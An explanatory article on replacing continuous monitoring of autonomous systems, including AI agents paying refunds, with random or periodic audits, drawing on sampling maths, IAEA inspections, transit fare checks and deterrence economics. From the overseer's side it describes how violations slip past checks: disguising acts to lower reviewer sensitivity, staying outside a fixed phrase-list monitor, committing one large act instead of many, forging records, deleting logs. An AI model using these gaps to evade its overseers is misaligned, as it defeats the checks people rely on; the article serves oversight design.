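# Random and periodic audits in place of continuous monitoring of autonomous systems

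## What separates an audit from continuous monitoring

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include trading programs, warehouse robots and AI agents that handle a company's refunds. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the system and sets its rules, and a violation is an action that breaks a rule. In *continuous monitoring*, the overseer checks every action for violations, as it happens or soon after. In an *audit*, the overseer checks only some actions, or the system's state at some moments.

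People used audits long before autonomous systems existed, mostly because checking everything costs too much. Tax offices examine a small share of returns, and accountants test a sample of invoices. Whether audits can replace continuous monitoring depends on what the overseer wants from the checks and on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

Public transport without ticket gates is an everyday example of auditing. Riders board freely, and inspectors check tickets on some vehicles. In Vienna, up to 100 plain-clothes inspectors work each day in teams of two or three. They checked about 3.5 million passengers in a year when the network carried 873 million, or about one journey in 250, according to the operator's figures in VOL.AT's *"Fare Dodgers" Remain Rare in Vienna's Public Transport*. VIENNA.AT reported that a single ticket would cost €3.20 from January 2026, and riding without one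 would cost €135.

### Kinds of audit

Audits differ mainly in how the overseer picks the time or the target. A *periodic audit* comes at fixed intervals, so anyone who knows the schedule can predict it. In a *random audit*, the overseer picks the time or target by chance and keeps it secret until the check begins. Vienna's plain-clothes teams come close to this, though their checks follow a staff roster rather than a random draw. A *targeted audit* examines cases that a rule or score marks as suspicious, as when an inspector works only the tram lines with the worst record. An *idle-time check* is one that a machine runs on itself when its main work leaves capacity free, such as a controller testing its own memory between jobs. Because the workload sets the timing, the busiest hours may go unchecked.

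Checks that people can foresee still catch some violations. On 8 September 2025, Zurich's transport network held its first publicly announced inspection day, and about 220 staff checked some 40,000 passengers. ZVV (2025) reported that over 900 people had no ticket or only a partly valid one, despite notices in the vehicles and the press. Presumably few of them had planned to travel without a valid ticket. An announced check can catch people who are forgetful or uninformed, but a deliberate fare dodger who reads the news can buy a ticket that day.

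Security specialists use the word "continuous" more loosely. In the glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* from NIST, the American standards institute, it means assessment "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". A weekly scan of a company's servers could qualify. Under the stricter definition used here, that scan is a periodic audit, so a supplier that promises continuous monitoring may be offering only periodic audits.

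### Probability, penalty and delay

Suppose a company runs AI agents that complete 100,000 tasks a day: they answer customers, change orders and pay refunds. A full review of one task costs $4 and catches 80% of violations. The *audit probability*, p, is the chance that the company audits a given action. The *sensitivity*, s, is the chance that an audit recognises a violation that is in front of it, so s is 0.8. Multiplying them gives the *detection probability*, q, the chance that the company catches a given violation:

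q = p × s

If the company reviews every task, p is 1, review costs $400,000 a day, and q is 0.8, so it still misses one violation in five. If it audits a random 1% of tasks, it pays $4,000 a day and q is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so it has a 0.8% chance of catching any single violation.

The cost and the detection probability have both fallen by a factor of 100, so the sample catches no more violations per dollar than continuous monitoring does. The case for replacing continuous monitoring with audits therefore has to rest on something other than the number of violations caught.

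Part of that case concerns incentives. The *gain*, g, is what a violator gets from a violation, and the *penalty*, F, is what the violator loses if caught. For a Viennese passenger without a ticket, g is the €3.20 saved and F is €135. An overseer can hope to deter a calculating violator when q × F exceeds g, so a large penalty can in principle make up for a small chance of detection. The overseer's *commitment*, its ability to bind itself to an audit policy and be believed, also matters. A company that announces a 1% audit and quietly drops it in a busy month lacks commitment, and its agents' operators may find out.

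Many violations can be noticed without being penalised. On Seattle's light rail in 2025, 7.8% of the riders whom staff checked had no valid fare and were too old to travel free. Of these, 60% received no warning because they refused to show identification, according to Seattle Transit Blog's *The status of fare evasion in Washington State* (2026). The inspectors recognised the violation in every case, but F was zero for most of the violators.

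*Detection delay* is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. It matters most when harm grows until someone notices, as when an AI agent keeps sending refunds to the wrong accounts. It matters less for a passenger without a ticket, who costs the operator one fare whether an inspector appears after two minutes or twenty. Two audit schemes with the same q can have very different delays.

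### Borderline cases

A reviewer who reads one page in fifty of a complete log of an agent's actions is conducting an audit, with p at 2%, even though the recording is continuous. The unread pages are still useful, because a reviewer who finds a violation on one page can go back through the other forty-nine. The company can therefore raise p after the fact, which it can't do for actions it didn't record.

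If nobody watches a camera, nothing is checked, so p is zero. The camera may still deter some thieves while they believe someone is watching. A guard who reviews the footage after a theft is carrying out a targeted audit, which the camera makes possible.

An automatic monitor that scans every action but can interpret few of them still counts, by definition, as continuous monitoring, so the term alone is no assurance that violations will be caught. Suppose the monitor scans all 100,000 tasks and recognises 0.8% of the violations. Then p is 1, s is 0.008, and q is 0.008, the same q the company gets by having capable reviewers read a random 1% of tasks.

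An audit and a monitor with equal values of q can also differ in which violations they catch. A random audit gives every violation that a reviewer could recognise the same small chance of exposure. A monitor that searches for a fixed list of phrases flags every violation containing one of them and misses all the others. An agent whose violations fall outside the list can repeat them indefinitely at no risk, whereas under a random audit each repetition carries a new risk of exposure.

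Some checks can count as either continuous monitoring or an audit, depending on which actions they are supposed to cover. The label is meaningful only once the overseer has specified those actions. In early 2026, Seattle's transit agency began testing inspections at station entrances, where staff check riders before they board. If staff stop everyone who enters one station between four and six o'clock, they are monitoring that entrance continuously for two hours and auditing the network as a whole.

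### Three jobs for a check

An overseer may want checks to deter violations, to catch them in time to limit the damage, or to estimate how common they are. A sample that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

Suppose that 2% of the company's tasks involve a violation, which makes 2,000 violations a day. The daily audit of 1,000 tasks will contain about 20 of them, and the reviewers will recognise about 16. Dividing 16 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives the correct rate of 20 per thousand. The number recognised will vary by chance, mostly between 8 and 24, so one day's audit puts the rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. A week of audits narrows that to roughly 1.6% to 2.4%, which gives the company a usable estimate of how its agents behave for $28,000. But the audit does almost nothing to stop damage, because about 1,984 violations a day still go unnoticed.

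The estimate depends on a random sample, however, and inspections designed to catch people seldom provide one. On Seattle's Link trains, staff called fare ambassadors checked 2.2% of riders from July to December 2025 and found 93% of them compliant, according to Sound Transit's *Fare Engagement Program Update* (2026). The 93% appears to include young people who legally ride free. Without them, about 85% of the riders checked in 2025 had a valid fare, by Seattle Transit Blog's account, compared with only 63% of all boardings.

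Staff made 986,304 checks that year. With a random sample of that size, chance could shift the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to explain the 22-point gap. One guess on the blog is that some riders dodge the ambassadors, and another is that some trains are too packed to inspect. Sound Transit links the higher figure to a visible expectation of fare checks, meaning that people pay when they can see an inspector coming. Any of these would make the sample unrepresentative, and doubling the number of inspections would not reduce that error.

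A neighbouring operator's figures caused similar confusion. Press coverage reported a 3% evasion rate on King County Metro bus routes with fare enforcement, alongside a 35% non-payment rate across the system. Metro told Seattle Transit Blog that the 3% was the share of fare checks that found a rider who had not paid, and that it does not track evasion by route.

Agencies that want a trustworthy fare evasion rate therefore tend to measure it separately. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Official Fare Compliance Series* (2025) uses a survey designed to estimate compliance, with stated confidence levels, on the Australian state's trains, trams and buses. A research review from the US National Academies also treats measuring evasion and choosing an inspection level as separate topics.

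Deterrence is harder to infer from the figures. If the inspection rate holds, a Viennese rider who never paid would meet an inspector about once in 250 journeys, and would pay a €135 fine after saving €800 in single fares. (Evasion would save a regular rider less than this, because the alternative is an annual pass.) On that arithmetic the fine deters very little, yet 96.6% of the passengers whom Vienna's inspectors checked had a valid ticket. That figure may overstate compliance for the same reasons as in Seattle, although inspectors in plain clothes are harder to see coming. Habit and honesty presumably explain much of the compliance, and an overseer should not count on either in a machine.

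People's beliefs about p also matter. In KNKX's *Sound Transit will add fare gates to busiest light rail stations* (2026), one Seattle rider said he had not met a fare enforcement officer in five years. The entrance inspections raise compliance, as Seattle Transit Blog notes, but only while staff are there.

### The price of checking everything

Seattle is moving from checking a sample of passengers' fares towards checking everyone's. On 27 August 2026, Sound Transit's board approved a pilot of fare gates at up to 14 stations (*Fare gates are coming to many Link stations*, 2026). Earlier studies had found that gates would cost more than the fares they recovered, but the agency says the network has grown enough to reverse that. KNKX puts the installation cost at about $87 million and the extra revenue at $32 million to $82 million a year. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom,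 so the agency is far from sure how many more passengers will pay because of the gates.

Putting a gate in front of every passenger does not stop all fare evasion. The San Francisco Bay Area's BART system is fully gated, yet its evasion rate has risen from 5% in 2017 to 10%, according to Seattle Transit Blog. The blog compares this unfavourably with the 2.4% that ungated Link recorded in 2019, when inspectors were reaching far more riders. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because KNKX reports that only around 85% of Link riders paid before the pandemic. This is hard to reconcile with 2.4% evasion unless the lower figure came from inspections and had the flaw described above.

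Checking everyone also produces more *false alarms*, reports of a violation where there was none. Young people ride Link free and often carry no card, so a gate would stop passengers who are entitled to board. KNKX reports that the agency plans to hand out more cards and may post staff to override the gates. These measures would add to the cost of the gates, which are meant to make staff checks unnecessary.

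In the company's case, suppose that only 50 violations occur a day and that reviewers wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks. Full review produces 40 genuine catches and about 1,000 false alarms a day, which someone has to sort. The 1% audit produces only about ten false alarms, which is manageable, but they make the estimate far too high. A company that treated every flag as a real violation would estimate the violation rate at 1.3%, when the true rate is 0.05%.

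At five minutes a task, full review would occupy more than a thousand people. With 50 violations a day among them, each reviewer would see one about once a month and would probably stop reading closely, so sensitivity could easily fall below 80%. Auditing does not solve this by itself, because the work is just as dull, but it leaves money for remedies. For $8,000 a day, two people could read each audited task, which would raise sensitivity from 80% to 96% if their mistakes were independent. Doing the same for every task would cost $800,000 a day.

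Continuous monitoring also intrudes more on customers' privacy. To review every task, the company's staff must read every customer's messages, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong, while a 1% audit exposes only one conversation in a hundred. If the review is automated, no person has to read the messages, but the monitoring program still needs access to all of them, and the company must protect any copies the program keeps.

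## How many checks are needed to catch a violation

Suppose again that 50 of the company's 100,000 daily tasks are violations. Under the random 1% audit, each violation has a 99.2% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that all 50 go unnoticed is much lower, and it falls further with each day of auditing. The company therefore needs far fewer reviews to learn whether its agents are breaking rules than to find every violation.

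Call f the share of actions that are violations, here 0.05%. An audit of one randomly chosen task finds a violation only if the task is one (probability f) and the reviewer recognises it (probability s). The audit therefore comes up empty with probability 1 − f × s. If the audits are independent, the chance that n of them all come up empty is that number multiplied by itself n times, and the chance P that at least one finds a violation is the remainder:

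P = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n

For the company, f × s is 0.0005 × 0.8 = 0.0004. A day's 1,000 audits have about a 33% chance of finding at least one violation, and a week's 7,000 have about a 94% chance. The week's audits catch only about three of the 350 violations on average, but one catch is enough reason for the company to search its logs for more.

Turning the formula round gives the number of audits needed for a chosen P:

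n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f × s)

If 0.1% of tasks are violations, the company needs about 3,740 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. The table gives approximate numbers for other violation rates, with s at 0.8.

| Share of tasks that are violations | 50% chance of a catch | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 | 373 | 574 |
| 0.1% | 867 | 3,740 | 5,750 |
| 0.01% | 8,660 | 37,400 | 57,600 |

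The number of audits needed does not depend on the size of the operation. A company with a million tasks a day and the same violation rate would also need about 3,740 audits, costing $15,000, while the cost of reviewing everything would rise from $400,000 to $4 million a day. Sampling is therefore a much cheaper way than full review to find out that violations are happening.

These figures are too optimistic if the audits are not independent. Suppose reviewers always recognise four types of violation and never recognise a fifth. Averaged over the five types, s is still 0.8. But if all the agents' violations are of one type, and each type is equally likely, the chance of catching one within a week drops from 94% to 78%, and more audits could never raise it above 80%.

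Auditing in batches causes a similar problem. The company might find it convenient to pick one of 100 agents each day and read all 1,000 of its tasks. Every task still has a 1% chance of review, but if a single faulty agent commits all 50 violations, the chance of finding any falls from 33% to 1% a day. Reviewers will find about 40 violations on the day the company picks that agent, but that may take months.

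### What a clean audit shows

Suppose that 1,000 audits find nothing and that reviewers never miss a violation. If the true violation rate were 0.3%, 1,000 clean audits would occur only about 5% of the time, so the company can put a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the rate. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound after n clean audits is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

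In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has had no complications in the first 100 operations cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples above 30, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it "very accurate for large n".

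When reviewers miss some violations, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). With s at 0.8, a day in which reviewers find no violations is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.375%, or 375 violations a day. A week with none found lowers the bound to about 54 a day.

The value of s must be accurate for the violations that actually occur. If an agent disguises its violations so well that reviewers recognise only one in ten, the bound after a clean week is about 430 a day. The company can test its reviewers by planting known violations among the audited tasks, but it can only plant the kinds it has thought of. The bound also limits only the number of violations, not their severity, so the remaining 54 could be trivial slips or large thefts.

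### Sampling from a small group

The formula for P assumes that a reviewer could pick the same task twice. This makes almost no difference to P when reviewers audit 1,000 of 100,000 tasks. The assumption does affect P in a small group of tasks, because each harmless task that a reviewer sets aside raises the share of violations among the rest.

If a group of N actions contains D violations, and the overseer audits n different actions with perfect sensitivity, the chance of missing every violation is

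C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose the agents pay 20 refunds above $1,000 in a day, two of them violations, and the company audits ten. The chance of missing both is (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24%, so the chance of a catch is 76%. The earlier formula would have put it at 65%. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for inspecting imported plants, likewise has separate methods for small and large lots.

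For imperfect reviewers, a simpler approximation works well:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n × s / N)^D

Here n/N is the audit probability p, so n × s / N is the detection probability q. Each of the D violations escapes with probability 1 − q, and the overseer catches at least one unless they all escape. For the company's 50 violations, this again gives 33%.

### One grave act

When D is 1, P equals q, which stays at 0.8% under a 1% audit whether the company handles 100,000 tasks a day or ten million. If the company sticks to 1,000 audits while its task volume grows tenfold, its chance of catching a single disastrous act falls to 0.08%. It would have to audit 62.5% of its tasks, at a cost of $250,000 a day, to have an even chance of catching the act. A 95% chance is impossible because even full review catches only 80%.

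Repetition makes a violator much easier to catch. An agent that commits the same violation 87 times has about a 50% chance of being caught, and after 373 times the chance is 95%. If it skims $5 each time, it will have taken less than $1,900 after 373 violations. An agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong account in one transfer has a 99.2% chance of going undetected.

Limits on individual actions can bring the second case closer to the first. Suppose the company caps every refund at $500 and wants to catch any scheme that costs it $100,000 in a day. Such a scheme would need at least 200 violations. About 1,860 random audits, costing $7,440, would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Without the cap, the same audits would catch a single $100,000 refund about 1.5% of the time.

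### Choosing where to look

An overseer who knows something about where violations occur can audit some actions more heavily than others. In *stratified sampling*, the overseer divides the actions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each.

Suppose that 10,000 of the company's daily tasks are refunds, and that these contain 25 of the 50 violations. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 tasks includes about 100 refunds. If the company instead audits 500 refunds and 500 other tasks, its chance of catching at least one violation in a day rises from 33% to 68% with the same number of audits. The chance of catching a particular bad refund rises from 0.8% to 4%, while the chance of catching a particular violation elsewhere falls from 0.8% to 0.44%. The company can still estimate the overall violation rate if it counts each audited refund as 20 tasks and each other audited task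 as 180.

*Risk-weighted sampling* takes this further by giving each task its own chance of selection. A program scores each task for risk, and the company picks tasks at random, with a higher chance for those with higher scores. Low-scoring tasks still have a small chance of review, which they would not have if the company audited only the highest-scoring tasks.

If the company audits only the 1,000 tasks with the highest suspicion scores, and those contain 20 of the 50 violations, reviewers will catch 16 a day, compared with one every two or three days in a purely random audit. But they will never find the other 30, and the company has no way to learn that those violations exist. If the daily catch falls from 16 to five, the agents may be behaving better, or their violations may have moved to tasks that score low. Retraining the scoring program on past catches makes this problem worse,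 because those catches all come from tasks that it already rated as suspicious.

If the company kept 200 of the 1,000 audits random, it would catch slightly fewer violations each day, but it would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding at least one of the 30 hidden violations within a month. It would also get a rough but unbiased estimate of the overall violation rate. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose keeping some of their audits of AI researchers' understanding random or stratified so that auditors can track trends, though they expect risk cues to matter more when failures are rare.

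### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. They cannot measure every item, so they take samples, and the agency has had to decide how much certainty is enough. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisory group of technical experts submitted numerical estimates for four goals in 1977: the amount of missing material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm.

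The IAEA (2022) sets out the current definitions in its safeguards glossary. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. For a group of N similar items, the agency calculates the sample size as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. This is the small-group approximation solved for n, with s set to 1.

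If a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. Inspectors must measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones, 32 for a 50% chance, and 11 for a 20% chance. The IAEA commonly works with these three probabilities, which it calls high, medium and low verification levels. If each container held 8 kg, the thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 to reach the high level. A company trying to catch a single grave act has the same problem.

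A thief might instead take 40 grams from every container. Every container in the sample will then be short, but the inspectors' instruments must be able to detect a 2% shortfall. The agency therefore distinguishes between items that are mostly empty, partly empty and very slightly short, and divides its sample among measurement methods suited to each. It also warns that the achieved detection probability can fall below the chosen verification level, because inspectors may select a defective item and fail to identify it as defective. The IAEA's "selection probability" and "identification probability" roughly correspond to p and s.

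Inspectors also compare the operator's declared amounts with their own measurements across the whole sample, since shortfalls too small to stand out individually can add up to a significant total. The company could do the same with its refunds. Suppose the reviewers' estimates of the correct refund typically differ from the amount paid by $20 in either direction. An agent that overpays by $3 each time would not stand out in a single review. Over 1,000 audited refunds, however, the average difference should stay within about $1.25 of zero if the agent pays correctly, so a $3 excess would be obvious. This works only if the reviewers' errors cancel out. If they all use the same outdated price list, auditing more refunds will not remove the error.

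### Random visits in place of monthly ones

The IAEA also randomises the timing of some inspections. At a plant in Japan that makes plutonium fuel, inspectors used to come on scheduled dates 11 times a year, in addition to an annual stocktake. Each visit lasted two days and took 14 person-days of inspectors' work, or 154 a year, as Nagatani, Asano and colleagues explain in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*. The operator spent more than twice as much effort supporting inspections and shut the plant down for the 22 days of visits.

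Nagatani and colleagues describe a plan to replace those visits with random, short-notice ones. Inspectors would notify the plant at 8:30 a.m. The operator would then have 15 to 20 minutes to hand over a list of its nuclear material, and the inspectors would pick their sample by nine, when material starts to move. They would begin with any selected items due to enter production that day. If a selected item was already in use, portable cameras would monitor it until the work was finished. Because the plant could keep running, it would regain about a month of normal operation each year.

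The plan would replace scheduled visits with random ones, but it also depended on more frequent reporting and more automatic measurement. The operator would report its stocks about once a week instead of once a month, and inspectors would check the accounts for missing material just as often. Automatic instruments would measure plutonium as it moved through the plant and send the readings to the inspectors' office. Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues (2016) report in *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* that the new system reached facilities at the site from August 2008, and that random inspections there took fewer person-days.

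At plants that make uranium fuel, the main difficulty is that material can arrive and leave between inspectors' visits. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a summary of trials involving Westinghouse's plant in South Carolina, describes a way to address this. The operator declares what each item contains before it knows whether an inspection will follow, and newly declared items should stay available for checking, so that every declared item has some chance of being inspected. Osabe and Okamura, in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, expected that short-notice random inspections could reduce the number of interim inspections at a Japanese plant if the method worked ideally.

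The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how long the item stays available. If an item leaves after ten days, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of 12 inspections on random days of the year takes place while it is there. If it stays for 30 days, the chance is about 64%. Inspectors who arrive in time must still select the item and recognise what is wrong with it. The company has an easier job because a logged task remains available for as long as the company keeps the log.

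## How detection probability and penalty combine to deter

Suppose outside contractors run the company's agents, and a contractor saves $10 each time its agent skips a required identity check. Under the random 1% audit, the company catches 0.8% of these violations. A $100 fine would cost the contractor an average of 80 cents per violation, so skipping the check would still pay. A $1,250 fine would raise the average cost to $10, equal to the saving, so any larger fine would make skipping the check lose money on average.

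The theory behind this arithmetic comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. People break a rule, Becker (1974) argues in *Crime and Punishment*, when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. The case for rare audits with large penalties then takes four steps:

1. A violator goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the average penalty, so the overseer needs q × F to be at least g.
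2. Violators care only about that product. A 10% chance of losing $100 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing $1,000.
3. Detection costs the overseer money, because reviewers need paying. A larger fine costs almost nothing, because it only moves money from the violator to someone else.
4. The overseer can therefore lower q, raise F in proportion, and get the same deterrence for less.

If the company reviewed every task, a fine of $12.50 would be enough, but the reviews would cost $400,000 a day. The 1% audit with a $1,250 fine deters the same contractor for $4,000 a day, and a 0.1% audit with a $12,500 fine does so for $400. The four steps don't limit how far the company can lower the audit rate and raise the fine. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy brings the chance of conviction arbitrarily close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The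 Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set the limit at the violator's entire wealth, the most a fine can take.

If the company also takes back the gain, the violator keeps g only when it escapes detection, so the company needs q × F to be at least (1 − q) × g, where F is the penalty on top of returning the $10. The necessary fine then falls only from $1,250 to $1,240 under the 1% audit, but from $12.50 to $2.50 under full review. A company that only reverses the bad refunds it finds is relying on its contractors' honesty, because confiscation alone never deters a calculating violator, who loses nothing when caught and keeps the money the rest of the time.

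An overseer may not want to deter every violation. If a skipped identity check causes $40 of fraud on average and has a 0.8% chance of being detected, a $5,000 fine makes the average penalty equal to the harm. A contractor that would save $60 by skipping the check would still skip it, and economists would count that as a net benefit. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best detection probability is lower than the one that equates penalty and harm, because the last few violators gain almost as much as they harm others and deterring them isn't worth the extra enforcement. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains. The company need not value its contractors' savings from cheating either, but it should stop adding audits when further audits would cost more than the harm they prevent.

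### When the violator cannot pay

Suppose a contractor has left a $500 deposit with the company and has nothing else to lose. Under the 1% audit, a violation costs the contractor at most $4 on average, so it will take the $10. To deter it, the company must raise q to 2%, which takes 2,500 audits a day and costs $10,000. With a $100 deposit, the company needs 12,500 audits a day, which cost $50,000. If the deposit is below $12.50, even full review will not deter the contractor.

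Economists call this problem *limited liability*, and it gets worse when violations are frequent. A contractor with $5,000 can pay at most four fines of $1,250. If it has already committed 1,000 violations, it can expect about eight fines, so one more violation adds almost nothing to its expected loss.

An overseer with too few audits to deter everyone can still deter some people by concentrating enforcement on a subset of potential offenders, such as taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters, an idea Polinsky and Shavell mention from Lando and Shavell. If every contractor has a $500 deposit and the company can do only 1,000 audits a day, spreading them evenly deters nobody. The company could instead announce that this month it will audit only the contractors who handle a particular 40,000 of the daily tasks. Each of those tasks would have a 2.5% chance of being audited, just enough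 to remove the profit from cheating, and the other contractors would behave no worse than before.

Complete logs allow smaller fines to deter repeat violators. Suppose the company reviews the contractor's entire log whenever an audit catches a violation, and fines every violation it recognises. If the contractor commits 300 violations, random audits have about a 91% chance of exposing at least one. The review will then uncover most of the others, so each violation has roughly a 73% chance of bringing a fine. A fine of about $14 per violation is then enough to outweigh the gain, compared with $1,250 for a contractor that commits only one violation and about $160 per violation for one that stops at ten.

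The company can therefore prevent large-scale cheating without ruinous fines. It has to tolerate some small-scale cheating, because with a $50 fine and a full search after each detected violation, a contractor that stops before about 35 violations still expects a profit.

Penalties other than fines can also deter. Polinsky and Shavell recommend prison only once the fine has reached its limit, because prison is expensive for everyone. The company's equivalent of prison is ending the contract. A contractor that earns $2,000 a month from the company has much more to lose than its $500 deposit.

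### When every offence carries the same penalty

If the largest possible penalty is the cheapest policy, every offence should carry it, and then a violator has no reason to prefer a small offence to a large one. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He called the incentive to choose the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*.

Suppose the company fines a contractor $1,250 for each violation it detects. A contractor can save $10 by skipping an identity check, or have its agent send a $500 refund to a friend. The average penalty for either violation is $10, so the fine barely deters the skipped check and leaves an expected profit of $490 on the theft. A flat fine of $62,500 would remove the profit from both. But a contractor that intends to cheat anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the risk, would then choose the theft.

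Penalties therefore have to rise with the gain, so the penalty for a small violation must stay well below the maximum. The company then can't cut its audits of small violations as far as Becker's argument suggests. For large violations, the penalty may be limited by what contractors can pay. If that limit is $5,000, deterring a $500 theft takes a detection probability of 10%, and so an audit probability of 12.5%. The company can afford to audit at that rate if it does so only where such thefts are possible. With 200 refunds of about that size a day, it would need 25 audits a day, costing $100 in total.

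Jeremy Bentham advised that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. Becker pointed out that this holds when either certainty or severity is already fixed, but that an authority able to choose both should often raise both for worse offences. Becker found that pattern in American figures for 1960. Courts convicted someone in about 58% of known cases of murder and non-negligent manslaughter, and state prisoners held for those crimes served an average of 121 months before their first release. For larceny, the figures were about 11% and 20 months. Becker acknowledged that the conviction rates are rough estimates, but the differences are large.

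### Penalties that fall on the innocent

Large penalties are especially hard to defend when audits produce false alarms. In the earlier example, with 50 violations a day and reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks, the daily audit catches only 0.4 violations on average and raises about ten false alarms. If the company fined everyone its reviewers flagged, about 96% of the fines would fall on contractors who had done nothing wrong. This share rises as deterrence improves, because there are fewer guilty contractors to fine.

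An honest contractor with 1,000 tasks a day would receive a $1,250 fine about once every ten days, which averages 12.5 cents per task. It would have to charge the company more or leave. In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a contractor that may be fined anyway has less to lose by cheating. Stigler made the same point about convicting the innocent. If reviewers flag a violation with probability s and a harmless task with probability a, the average penalty for cheating exceeds the average penalty for honesty by p × (s − a) × F. With s at 0.8, the fine needed to deter cheating is $1,250 if reviewers never flag harmless tasks, about $1,266 if they flag 1% of them, and $2,500 if they flag 40%.

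The usual remedy is to confirm a violation before punishing it. If a second reviewer checks every flagged task, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, false alarms drop from about ten a day to one every ten days. The second reviews cost only about $42 a day. But both reviewers must recognise a real violation, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%, and the company must raise the fine to about $1,560 or audit a quarter more tasks. About one fine in four would still be unjust at this low violation rate.

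Reviewers may also become reluctant to flag anything. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and eighteenth-century English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser capital crimes. A reviewer who knows that a flag will cost a small contractor $1,250 may give the contractor the benefit of the doubt. If this cuts sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the necessary fine doubles to $2,500, which gives the reviewer even more reason to hesitate.

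### Attitudes to risk

Becker's conclusion that only the product of q and F matters applies to people who are indifferent to risk. In general, he writes the value of an offence to the violator as

q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where Y is the violator's income, including the gain, and U is the satisfaction that an amount of money brings. A *risk-averse* person dislikes gambles, so a large loss hurts more than in proportion to its size. For such a person, doubling F deters more than doubling q. A *risk-loving* person enjoys gambles, and the reverse holds.

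Suppose a contractor has $2,000 and values money logarithmically, so that losing half its money is equally bad however much it has. Under the 1% audit, a fine of about $930 deters it from taking the $10, compared with $1,250 for a contractor that is indifferent to risk. Under full review, a fine of about $12.50 deters either contractor. Attitudes to risk therefore matter most when an overseer relies on rare audits and large penalties.

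Polinsky and Shavell were the first to find, in 1979, that the largest possible fine can be a mistake when people are risk-averse, even though risk aversion makes large fines deter more. Some people will still break the rule, and a rare, enormous fine exposes them to a risk they would pay to avoid. Society also loses, because to keep deterrence constant as the fine rises, the authority has to cut the detection probability more than proportionally, so it collects less in fines. If people are sufficiently risk-averse, the lost revenue outweighs the savings on enforcement.

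This objection doesn't apply if everyone obeys the rule and the authority never punishes anyone by mistake, because then nobody bears the risk. The company can't meet the second condition because it has false alarms.

### What violators believe and what they hide

A contractor responds to the detection probability it believes it faces. If it thinks the company audits 0.2% of tasks when the true figure is 1%, it will expect the $1,250 fine to cost it only $2 per violation on average, and the company would need a $6,250 fine to deter it. Experience may not correct the mistake. Under the 1% audit, a contractor that cheats 100 times has a 45% chance of never being fined, and it may then conclude that nobody is checking. The company can help by publishing how many audits it carries out, or by telling contractors whenever it audits one of their tasks.

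Disclosing only part of the penalties can deter better than disclosing all of them. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants could lie at the risk of a fine of varying size. They lied less when told only part of the range of fines, in particular the minimum, than when told everything. In a long-running business relationship, contractors would probably learn the true range from one another, so the company shouldn't rely on their ignorance.

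Violators may also spend money to avoid detection. Suppose a contractor can pay $3 to forge a convincing record of an identity check, which cuts the reviewers' sensitivity from 80% to 20%. The contractor's gain from cheating falls to $7, but its average penalty falls from $10 to $2.50, so cheating is profitable again. The company would need a fine of $3,500 to deter it.

Polinsky and Shavell list greater efforts to avoid detection among the drawbacks of high penalties. But a forgery prepared in advance lowers the average penalty by the same $7.50 under a 1% audit with a $1,250 fine as under full review with a $12.50 fine. Once the contractor learns that the company has selected one of its violations for review, however, its expected loss is $1,000 under the 1% audit and only $10 under full review, so bribing the reviewer or deleting the log is worth a hundred times as much under the 1% audit.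 An overseer that relies on large penalties therefore has to secure its records and keep secret which tasks it will audit until the contractor can no longer interfere.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Criminologists who study real offenders mostly find that *certainty*, the chance of punishment, deters more than *severity*, its size. The most influential statement of this finding is Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. *Five Things About Deterrence* (National Institute of Justice, 2016), which summarises the review for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even very harsh punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Taken at face value, this undermines Becker's advice to combine a low chance of punishment with a very harsh one.

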